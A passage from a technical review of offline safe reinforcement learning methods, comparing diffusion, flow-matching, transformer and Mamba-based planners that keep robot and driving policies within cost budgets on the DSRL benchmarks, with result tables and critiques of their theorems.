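The swap changes both mechanisms at once, so a weak cost gradient may not be the only cause. On CarRun, the swapped version earned more than twice the best recorded return, so it had left the range of the data. The return condition may have pushed it there, as a high requested return probably did with CDT's deterministic version on the same task. In a separate test, removing the budget condition from SDGD led to violations, while removing the reward gradient lowered the return.

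### How reward guidance raises cost

If the program sampled exactly from p*, the reward preference would never push a plan over budget, because the middle factor gives every such plan zero probability. But the reward predictor learns from all trajectories, including those with high costs. In the toy dataset from the discussion of CDT, trajectory B has a return of 80 and a cost of 7, and D has a return of 110 and a cost of 30. For a noisy plan that could become either, the predictor estimates a return of 95. The gradient of that estimate points toward D, even under a budget of 10.

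Chen and colleagues counter this with Feasible Trajectory Relabeling. They subtract a penalty from the return label of every trajectory that has a violation near its start, and train the reward predictor on the new labels. A setting called the feasible length, f, determines how many early steps count. The penalty must be larger than

(r_max − r_min) · (1 − γᴸ) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, γ is the discount factor and L is the length of the plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and plans of 32 steps, this is 27.5, the highest return that such a plan can have. Even the most rewarding plan with an early violation then ranks below the least rewarding plan without one.

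A plan whose violations all come after the first f steps keeps its full return, but the program makes new plans as the agent moves, so a late violation in one plan becomes an early violation in a later one. A more serious limitation is that the penalty formula doesn't include the budget. The penalty could therefore discourage early costs as strongly under a budget of 30 as under a budget of 10, and leave part of the larger budget unused.

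In tests without relabeling, stronger reward guidance raised returns but pushed costs over the limit. With relabeling, SDGD stayed safe, and a larger f made it more cautious. The balance between return and cost still depends on w and λ, as results from the MetaDrive driving simulator show. The columns run from the lowest to the highest λ that Chen and colleagues tried, and each cell gives return and normalized cost.

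| Budget guidance | Weakest reward guidance | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 39; 0.14 | 42; 0.39 | 49; 0.78 | 51; 1.84 |
| w = 2 | 40; 0.13 | 42; 0.36 | 44; 0.59 | 46; 0.87 |
| w = 4 | 41; 0.11 | 43; 0.30 | 42; 0.41 | 45; 0.52 |
| w = 8 | 41; 0.11 | 43; 0.16 | 35; 0.18 | 31; 0.21 |

Only one of the 16 combinations is unsafe, so the method doesn't need precise tuning on these roads. In the top row, stronger reward guidance raises the cost thirteenfold and the return by 12 points. In the bottom row, the cost barely changes, but the strongest reward guidance lowers the return, which suggests that the two signals conflict.

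Chen and colleagues also prove that, with high probability,

cost with relabeling ≤ cost without relabeling − η · |r| · Γ + e.

Here η is the strength of the reward guidance, r is the penalty and e allows for approximation error. Γ measures how much a move away from early violations also lowers total cost. The theorem assumes that Γ is positive, and the result depends mainly on this assumption. The theorem compares the planner's cost with and without relabeling, and the budget doesn't appear in it. For example, if the cost is 30 without relabeling, the reduction is 8 and e is 2, the theorem allows a cost of 24 even when the budget is 10. Raising the penalty may not keep improving the bound, because the proof uses an approximation for small changes and e would probably grow as well.

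### Results at a budget of 10

The main comparison covers all 38 DSRL tasks, with three training runs and 20 episodes per run. The baselines include FISOR, a diffusion policy from Zheng and colleagues that aims to avoid violations altogether and takes no budget.

| Method | Safe tasks, of 38 | Average return | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 33 | 0.70 |
| FISOR | 27 | 35 | 1.90 |
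| CAPS | 21 | 35 | 1.66 |
| CCAC | 20 | 18 | 5.38 |
| CDT | 16 | 41 | 2.61 |
| TREBI | 14 | 28 | 1.94 |

(Chen and colleagues' own total for TREBI is 15, but only 14 of its individual scores are at or below 1.)

CDT has the highest average return in this table because it often earned reward by exceeding the budget. On the 15 tasks where both methods were safe, SDGD's return averaged 42 and CDT's 35.

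SDGD's advantage over FISOR in the averages comes from the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR's costs were 8 to 16 times the budget. On the other 34 tasks, both methods had an average return of 33, and FISOR's average normalized cost was slightly lower, at 0.61 against 0.66. However, SDGD was safe on 33 of those tasks and FISOR on 27. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out that DSRL limits only the average cost of an episode, so the comparison doesn't show whether FISOR achieves its stricter aim.

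SDGD exceeded the budget on PointCircle1, with a normalized cost of 2.74, and on DroneCircle, with 4.56. On DroneCircle its return was also lower than that of the worst recorded trajectory, while FISOR had a return of 49 at almost no cost. SDGD also had low returns on some tasks where it was safe. On Walker2d with a speed limit, it used 98% of the budget for a return of 9, whereas CAPS had a return of 80 and a cost near zero. On the two CarButton tasks its return was negative. On CarCircle1, where CDT, B2R and RCDT all exceeded looser budgets, SDGD was safe but had a return of only 14.

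Seven of SDGD's 36 safe scores are between 0.90 and 0.98. Each is an average over 60 episodes, so repeating the experiment could move some of them above 1.

The comparison omits B2R, from Su and colleagues, and BCRL, from Brahmanage and Kumar. Both did well on the same 38 tasks, but their published scores are averages over three looser budgets, so those scores can't be used in the comparison. B2R needs a separate network for each budget, but that wouldn't prevent a test at a single budget.

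QPT, the transformer that was safe on all 38 tasks, was later tested at the same budget. Its average return was 15 points higher than SDGD's in Safety-Gymnasium, 23 points higher in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 29 points higher in MetaDrive. Differences in how the two groups ran their tests probably explain part of the gap, because CDT also scored 12 points higher in QPT's tests than in SDGD's on both sets of robot tasks. In MetaDrive, CDT's two scores differ by only 4 points, so most of QPT's lead there is likely to be real.

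### Changing the budget, and the time per decision

Chen and colleagues also ran a single trained SDGD model at budgets of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. Its cost stayed below each limit, and its return rose as the limit loosened. Most baselines either exceeded the tightest budget or were too cautious at the loosest. The rising return is evidence that SDGD responds to the budget, because a planner unaffected by the budget would have had the same return at all three.

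In another test, they raised the limit during an episode from 1 to 3 and then to 10. SDGD kept its cost below each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. As in Guo and colleagues' test of CCAC, the limit only increased, which is easier to handle than a decrease.

SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor, almost twice as many as TREBI. At that speed, a 1,000-step episode takes about eight minutes, and the 60 episodes used for one benchmark score take about eight hours if run sequentially. Chen and colleagues list faster sampling and tests outside simulation as goals for future work.

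### The same division a year earlier

The Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner (TCDP) handled the budget by conditioning and reward by a gradient before SDGD did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues presented it in May 2025 in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*. Its target is p(τ | C(τ) ≤ κ) · exp(βR(τ)), which is SDGD's target in another notation.

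To counter the pull toward high-cost trajectories, TCDP rescales returns by their rank among trajectories under the same constraint. In the toy dataset, D has the highest return overall, but B has the highest return among trajectories with a cost of 10 or less. If each ranks first in its own group, both get a top score, so the reward gradient should favor D less. Unlike SDGD's penalty, this adjustment depends on the constraint.

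According to Zhang and colleagues, a practical benefit of this division is that TCDP has one setting, β, which stays the same at every budget. By contrast, CDT and a diffusion model conditioned on both return and cost need a suitable requested return for every budget, and TREBI needs a penalty strength that works across budgets. Zhang and colleagues say TCDP outperforms the baselines on most DSRL tasks, especially in driving, but their three-page abstract contains no scores.

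### Conditioning on both return and cost

Another planner from 2026 uses classifier-free guidance for return and cost together, and its average costs came unusually close to the requested ones. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, trained one diffusion model on all nine MetaDrive tasks. It generates a sequence of actions from the recent states, a short text description of the task and an example of expert driving. The guided estimate is

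ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω · [ε(x, R) − ε(x, ∅)] + ω · [ε(x, C) − ε(x, ∅)],

where R is the requested return and C is the remaining cost. Return and cost share a single weight ω, so a user can't strengthen the cost guidance alone, as SDGD's w allows.

The table shows the results of changing the budget without retraining, averaged over the nine tasks. The returns are in the simulator's own units.

| Budget | Realized cost | Budget gap | Return |
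|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.3 | −0.7 | 286 |
| 25 | 23.1 | −1.9 | 270 |
| 20 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 254 |
| 0 | 1.3 | +1.3 | 164 |

These small gaps partly reflect averaging and selection. At a budget of 25, the costs on individual tasks ranged from 18.8 to 25.2, so the model was more cautious on some roads than the average suggests. Guan and colleagues kept the best model from each of three training runs and tested each for ten episodes. They also multiplied the requested cost by a correction factor chosen by hand; PLS automates a similar search.

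An average cost just below the budget also leaves many episodes above it. At a budget of 20, the standard deviation was 3.3, even after averaging each episode's cost across all nine tasks. If these averages were spread symmetrically around their mean of 19.9, almost half exceeded 20.

A version of CDT adapted to the nine tasks also followed the budget, with costs of 28.3, 22.2 and 18.5 at budgets of 30, 25 and 20. At a budget of 0, its cost was 8.6. Its return was less than half of CDCP's at each of the three higher budgets, so CDCP's clearest advantage was in reward.

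### Checking finished plans

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* introduces MPDiffuser, which predicts a plan's cost only after denoising it, so it avoids TREBI's problem with noisy trajectories. MPDiffuser generates 16 plans, rejects those whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and selects the one with the highest predicted return from the rest. If every plan is over budget, it selects the one with the lowest predicted cost.

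This selection works only if the plans are physically possible. A planner can generate a sequence of states that looks safe and rewarding but would not result from its planned actions. MPDiffuser therefore uses two networks in each denoising pass. The first adjusts the states to fit the planned actions, and the second adjusts states and actions together to fit the task.

In one test, a pendulum had to balance upright without exceeding a speed limit. With the second network alone, the success rate rose from 62% with one plan to 91% with eight, then fell to 66% with 64, because larger sets more often included an impossible plan with an attractive prediction. With both networks, the success rate was 93% with eight plans and 91% with 64.

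MPDiffuser was safe on all seven DSRL tasks tested, based on the usual average over budgets of 20, 40 and 80. On CarCircle1, it had a return of 50 and a normalized cost of 0.85, compared with 60 and 1.73 for CDT. Its cost also depended on settings other than the budget. The researchers tuned the guidance settings separately for each task, and a user can make the trained model more or less cautious by adjusting its return and cost settings.

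The budget check is also weak early in an episode. On the speed-limit tasks, a plan covers 32 steps and each step costs at most 1, so no plan can cost more than 32. Under a budget of 80, the check accepts every plan until the agent has incurred a cost of at least 48. Like CAPS, the rule does not reserve any of the budget for later steps.

Tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, compared MPDiffuser's parts more closely. The robot incurred a cost when its body tilted more than about 18 degrees, and the budget was 10. Over 1,250 trials, MPDiffuser's normalized cost was 0.91, compared with 1.05 for the second network alone and 1.58 for Decision Diffuser. MPDiffuser also ran on the real robot, but there it generated only one plan at a time, so it couldn't choose between plans. Neither it nor an ordinary controller incurred any cost, so the real trial didn't test the budget.

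### Flow matching

Flow matching can generate plans faster than diffusion because it often needs fewer steps. During training, a program mixes noise τ₀ with a recorded trajectory τ₁ to get (1 − t)τ₀ + tτ₁, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the trajectory, τ₁ − τ₀. To make a plan, the program starts from noise and moves in the predicted direction at each step.

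Two safe planners use flow matching, but neither lets a user set a total cost for the episode. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) uses control barrier functions, which restrict how a plan may approach the edge of a safe region. *EpiFlow* (2026) learns which states allow the agent to remain safe, and its finished policy takes only the current state and random noise as inputs. A flow-matching network could take a budget as a condition, as SDGD's denoising network does, and might need less than the eight minutes that SDGD takes for a long episode.

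## Late 2025–2026: several constraints, changed environments and correction at run time

After training, a user may not only change the budget but also redefine what counts as a violation, impose several limits at once, or move the policy to a new environment. Four methods from late 2025 and 2026 address these cases. *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues) introduces CoPDT, which infers the current constraint from an example. *CORMA*, from October 2026, handles up to three budgets together. *Safe-CDT* adjusts the return and cost targets in a new environment. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces SAS, which steers a trained transformer with trajectories that the transformer itself generates.

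All the reported tests were run in simulators. The theory behind each method covers something different, and none of it ensures that every real episode stays within budget.

| Method | What can change | Tests | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPDT | The constraint and its budget | 26 tasks, plus transfer tests | Average cost |
| CORMA | Two or three budgets at once | 12 tasks | Average cost for each constraint |
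| Safe-CDT | The environment and the budget | One main pair of tasks, and some others | The probability of safety over a limited number of episodes |
| SAS | The environment | 20 tasks with costs, plus walking robots | Whether a generated trajectory stays close to the data |

### How CoPDT identifies the constraint

Two tasks may have the same robot and the same budget but different speed limits, such as 1.0 and 2.0. A single policy for both tasks needs information about which limit applies. CoPDT gets this information from one expert trajectory per task, in which every step has a cost of 0 or 1. An earlier approach used short excerpts, but violations are often too rare to appear in them.

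CoPDT passes each step's state, action and reward through one small network if the step's cost was 0 and through another if it was 1. It averages all the outputs into a summary of the task, which the policy takes as an extra input. A step at a speed of 1.5 has a cost of 1 under a speed limit of 1.0 and a cost of 0 under a limit of 2.0, so the same driving produces two different summaries. During training, three further networks use the summary to predict the next state, the reward and the cost, so it has to contain the information they need.

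Xue and colleagues tested this on two Circle tasks, using trajectories from the same policy in both. CoPDT's summaries separated the tasks, while an ordinary network confused them. But if the example contains no violations, every step goes through the first network and the cost labels add no information. The method also requires costs of 0 or 1, so it can't handle graded costs such as the torque cost in SaFormer.

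### Choosing a return to match the budget

When Xue and colleagues varied CDT's two requests separately on PointButton1, its realized cost changed greatly with the requested return but little with the requested cost. Haroon and Fleming also varied the requested cost, under a budget of 25, and CDT's realized cost stayed between 37.8 and 40.9 on CarGoal1 and near 100 on PointButton1. Requesting a lower cost did work on the speed-limit and Circle tasks.

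CoPDT sets its own target return. A network learns the distribution of returns-to-go for each state and cost-to-go in the data. At every step, CoPDT draws 1,000 values from this distribution and uses a high quantile as the target. If the predicted mean is 60 with a standard deviation of 10, the 0.8 quantile is about 68. SaFormer sets its targets similarly, but CoPDT lacks SaFormer's critic, which rejects costly actions.

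The quantile is supposed to fall as the budget runs down, so that the policy becomes more cautious. But under the published formula, with its settings of 0.99 and 0.8, the quantile stays at 0.8 until the agent has overspent, and only then falls. Taking the larger of the formula's two values instead of the smaller would make the quantile fall from 0.99 to 0.8 as the agent uses up its budget.

### One policy for 26 tasks

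The tests covered 16 navigation tasks and 10 speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80. The table gives results averaged over the four budgets.

| Method | Return | Normalized cost | Safe tasks, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, one policy per task | 56 | 2.19 | 7 |
| CoPDT, one policy per task | 40 | 1.11 | 16 |
| CDT with an example excerpt, one policy for all tasks | 58 | 4.38 | 7 |
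| CoPDT, one policy for all tasks | 38 | 1.45 | 16 |

CoPDT was safe on more than twice as many tasks as CDT, but its return was much lower. On the four Button tasks, the shared policy scored between −2 and 8, so it did almost nothing useful. A policy with a constant cost of 21 would also count as safe under these four budgets. A separate sweep of budgets from 10 to 100 gives better evidence that the budget controls CoPDT's behavior, since its cost and return both rose with the budget on four point-robot tasks.

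The shared policy was safe on 12 of the 16 navigation tasks but only 4 of the 10 speed-limit tasks. An ablation suggests that the generated returns are responsible for both results. Without them, the policy was safe on only 2 navigation tasks but 6 speed-limit tasks. On the two ant tasks, which have speed limits of 2.57 and 2.62, CoPDT's normalized costs were 4.89 and 3.42 with generated returns and 1.65 and 0.71 without them.

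Separating steps by cost made less difference. When an ordinary network summarized the expert example instead, the policy was safe on 15 tasks rather than 16. The separation helped more when the examples came from unseen, low-return trajectories, where the average normalized cost was 1.63 with it and 2.73 without it.

Users can also make CoPDT more or less cautious by changing the quantile, without retraining. When Xue and colleagues tuned the quantile for each task, the single-task policies were safe on 23 tasks instead of 16. This tuning is a manual version of the PLS search by Wachi and colleagues, and it needs similar live trials to find which setting is safe.

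The theorem compares CoPDT's expected discounted cost with the behavior policy's, so it doesn't directly limit cost to the budget. It is also loose, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a combined error of 0.001 in the policy and its targets allows about 20 extra units of cost.

### New speed limits

Xue and colleagues tested CoPDT on three robots with speed limits that were not in its training data, at a budget of 10. The normalized cost was 0.01 for HalfCheetah, 2.18 for Ant and 9.96 for Hopper. They concluded that the policy needed further training before it could be used under new constraints.

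Training on six speed limits instead of two helped. The table shows the normalized costs in both cases. Of the four limits in the table, 2.4 and 0.35 lie outside the training range, and the other two lie within or close to it.

| Robot and new limit | Trained on two limits | Trained on six limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2.52 | 2.18 | 1.56 |
| Ant, 2.4 | 3.28 | 2.34 |
| Hopper, 0.56 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
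| Hopper, 0.35 | 21.68 | 4.57 |

Of the four results with six limits, only the one for Hopper is safe. The two original Hopper limits, 0.37 and 0.74, were far apart, so adding limits between them probably made that result safe.

Fine-tuning on ten expert trajectories from the new task was more reliable. At four of five new speed limits, it gave better returns and costs than training from scratch. The policy was already safe at the fifth limit, and fine-tuning made it worse. The expert trajectories have to come from someone who can already do the new task safely.

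### How CORMA combines several budgets

A delivery robot might have separate budgets for collisions and for speeding. The simplest extension of CDT gives each constraint its own cost-to-go token. With three constraints, each step has six tokens instead of four. A transformer compares tokens in pairs, so it makes about 2.25 times as many comparisons for the same number of steps.

CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a type of state-space model. Such a model reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size:

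hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ.

Here x is the new token, h is the memory and y is the output. In an ordinary state-space model, A, B and C are fixed. Mamba computes B, C and a scaling factor from each new token, so it can store one token and largely discard the next. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so six tokens per step take 1.5 times as much computation as four. CORMA takes 5 milliseconds per action, compared with 8 for CDT.

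Like CoPDT, CORMA generates its own return target, in three stages:

1. For each constraint, a small network called an expert predicts a distribution of returns from the recent steps and the remaining budget for that constraint alone. It trains on the cheaper half of the trajectories under that constraint, keeping only the fifth with the highest returns.
2. A router looks at the state and the fraction of each budget that remains, and gives each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
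3. The program multiplies the experts' distributions together, with each weight as an exponent, and draws the return target from the result.

The experts' distributions are Gaussian, so the combined mean is a weighted average of their means. An expert counts for more if its weight is higher or its prediction has a smaller standard deviation. Suppose the collision expert predicts a return of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the speed expert predicts 90 with a standard deviation of 15. With equal weights, the combined mean is 63. If the standard deviations are swapped, it is 87, which is far above the return the collision expert predicts is feasible.

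Taking the lowest prediction would be more cautious, but even that might be too high, because a return that is possible under each constraint separately may be impossible under all of them together. The router could learn to favor the tightest constraint, but it is trained to predict recorded returns accurately, and this training does not measure whether the policy stays within its budgets.

### CORMA on familiar combinations of budgets

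The tasks with two constraints limited high speed and either collisions or boundary crossings. The tasks with three also penalized low speed, so a robot could not stay safe by doing nothing. The researchers tested six Circle tasks with five combinations of budgets from the dataset. The table shows how many combinations each method handled while meeting every budget on average.

| Method | Two constraints, of 15 | Three constraints, of 15 |
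|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 | 11 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 6 | 8 |
| CCAC | 15 | 5 |
| CAPS | 15 | 4 |
| CDT | 4 | 1 |
| CoPDT | 3 | 0 |

With two constraints, the value-based methods CCAC and CAPS did as well as CORMA. Moving slowly helps satisfy both constraints, so these tasks may not require much coordination between budgets. CORMA outperformed both methods with three constraints. Its four failures were small, with normalized costs between 1.01 and 1.09.

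Average costs are a weaker guide to how many episodes break a limit when there are several constraints. The score is the largest of the normalized average costs, so it can be below 1 even if most episodes break some limit. For example, if each of three limits is broken in 20% of episodes and no episode breaks more than one, 60% of episodes break a limit.

In a harder test, the researchers removed every trajectory that met all the budgets, so the policy had no complete example to copy. CORMA still met the budgets on all 12 tasks, while its transformer version met them on 5 and CDT on 1. This is good evidence that CORMA can combine behavior from trajectories that each meet only some of the budgets.

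### How new the unseen combinations are

CORMA also met every budget on nine three-constraint tasks with budget combinations that were not in its data. CDT failed on all nine, with an average normalized cost of 1.85. However, the new combinations were within 5% of familiar ones, measured by the root mean square of the relative changes in the budgets. If every budget fell by 5% and the policy did not react, a normalized cost of 0.94 would rise only to 0.99. CORMA's normalized costs on familiar combinations were mostly between 0.89 and 0.95, so it could have passed many of these tests without responding to the new budgets.

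The researchers tested larger budget changes on only one task, in which a drone flies in a circle. CORMA met all three budgets there under "severe" changes of 10% to 15%. This test is more demanding because, if the actual cost stayed the same, a 15% budget cut would raise a normalized cost from 0.95 to 1.12. However, some of the new combinations loosened budgets. The researchers did not test halving one budget while doubling another.

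The theorem bounds the difference between CORMA's expected costs and those of an ideal safe policy, but it can't fill this gap because it assumes that the two policies' actions and targets remain similar under the new budgets. Over 1,000 steps, even a combined error of one in ten thousand per step allows a difference in expected cost of nearly 100 units.

### Moving CDT to a new environment

*Safe-CDT*, presented at ICML in 2026, keeps CDT but adjusts its return and cost targets during deployment, using estimates of which targets are achievable in the new environment and a cost-aware reweighting. It also fine-tunes the network lightly with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the frozen original weights.

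The estimates use the Wilson score, a formula for the plausible range of a success rate after a small number of trials. If a policy meets a target in 18 of 20 episodes, the observed rate is 90%, but the lower end of the 95% range is 70%. Even with 20 successes out of 20, the lower end is 84%. A program that relied on the lower end would choose cautious targets at first and relax them as successes accumulated.

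The main test moved the policy from CarGoal1 to CarGoal2. Both tasks use the same car, so this tested transfer to a harder course more than to a car that handles differently. Under a budget of 30, the policy had a mean cost of 8.56 and the lowest share of episodes over budget of the methods compared. Results on other pairs of tasks varied by environment.

The researchers also ran 150 tests with different cost targets and concluded that the cost target is a useful control after a move. By contrast, Haroon and Fleming found that changing the target had almost no effect on CarGoal1. Safe-CDT's fine-tuning and its changes to the return target could explain the difference.

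### Is a cost of 8.56 too cautious?

The budget gap is −21.4, and the normalized cost is 0.29. If the limit applies to the average cost, the policy is safe but leaves more than 70% of the budget unused. It is too cautious if a higher cost would have earned more reward.

Safe-CDT's cost of 8.56 on CarGoal2 probably comes with a low return, unless it found an unusually good policy. In tests by Xue and colleagues on the same task, FISOR and LSPC, which take no budget, had average costs of about 6 and 13, with returns of only 7 and 12. CoPDT had a return of 19 while using most of its budgets, and CDT had a return of 42 at an unsafe cost.

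If the limit applies to every episode, a large margin makes more sense. If costs followed an exponential distribution, with many low-cost episodes and a few high-cost ones, about 22% of episodes would exceed 30 when the mean is 20, and about 3% when the mean is 8.56. The method therefore succeeds at avoiding violations after a move, but the result is weak evidence that a user can choose a cost and get it.

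### Steering a transformer with its own predictions

SAS places a short sequence of states and actions before the first real step in the transformer's input, without changing the network or its targets. The transformer tends to continue the behavior in that sequence, much as a language model follows the examples in a prompt. Han and colleagues add a second network that predicts the next state, so the system can generate whole trajectories without a simulator.

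The method measures how familiar each state and action is, based on how often the policy would visit it. It then selects a prompt in two stages:

1. The program generates several trajectories from the starting state and finds the least familiar point in each. It keeps the trajectory whose least familiar point is the most familiar, and takes a few steps leading up to that point as a first prompt.
2. It generates more trajectories from this prompt and counts the steps in each at which a risk score doesn't rise. It takes the final prompt from the trajectory with the highest count.

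The risk score acts as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as a system moves. For example, the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl never rises, so a ball that starts below the rim stays below it. Similarly, a trajectory whose risk score never rises should stay in familiar states.

Familiar behavior isn't always safe, though. The selection uses no cost data, and the DSRL datasets deliberately include many high-cost trajectories. If most recorded drivers speed on a certain stretch of road, speeding there will look familiar. The selection doesn't use the budget either, so SAS can't make a policy follow a new one. When Han and colleagues combine SAS with CDT, only CDT's cost token tells the policy the user's budget.

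The theorem bounds the probability that the selected trajectory leaves the familiar region. That trajectory is a prediction, so the theorem doesn't limit the cost of a real episode, or even the average cost. One part of the bound shrinks as trajectories get longer, which is odd because a longer trajectory has more chances to leave the region.

### What the prompts achieve

Han and colleagues tested prompts on 12 navigation tasks with an ordinary Decision Transformer.

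| Version | Return | Normalized cost | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 37 | 1.24 | 89% |
| Randomly selected prompt | 39 | 1.13 | 90% |
| SAS prompt | 40 | 1.03 | 87% |

SAS lowered the average cost on 11 of the 12 tasks, but the failure rate barely changed. A randomly selected prompt achieved more than half of the cost reduction, which means that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the Lyapunov condition.

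With CDT, SAS lowered the average normalized cost on these tasks from 1.18 to 0.90 and left the return at 39. On eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, it lowered CDT's cost from 1.04 to 0.37 but halved the return, from 68 to 34. Imitating safe trajectories gave a return of 52 at a cost of 0.82, so it was the better choice there if the policy only needed to stay within the limit. The scores for CDT and safe imitation match those in the 2023 benchmark, so they may not come from new runs under the same conditions.

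In tests on walking robots without a cost budget, SAS reduced the failure rate from 54% to 46% for Walker2d and from 97% to 87% for a humanoid, but Hopper failed every time with or without it. These are standard tasks, so the results mostly show whether prompts can correct a policy's own errors. They are weaker evidence that SAS helps when the real environment behaves differently from the one in the data, which is the case that motivates the method.
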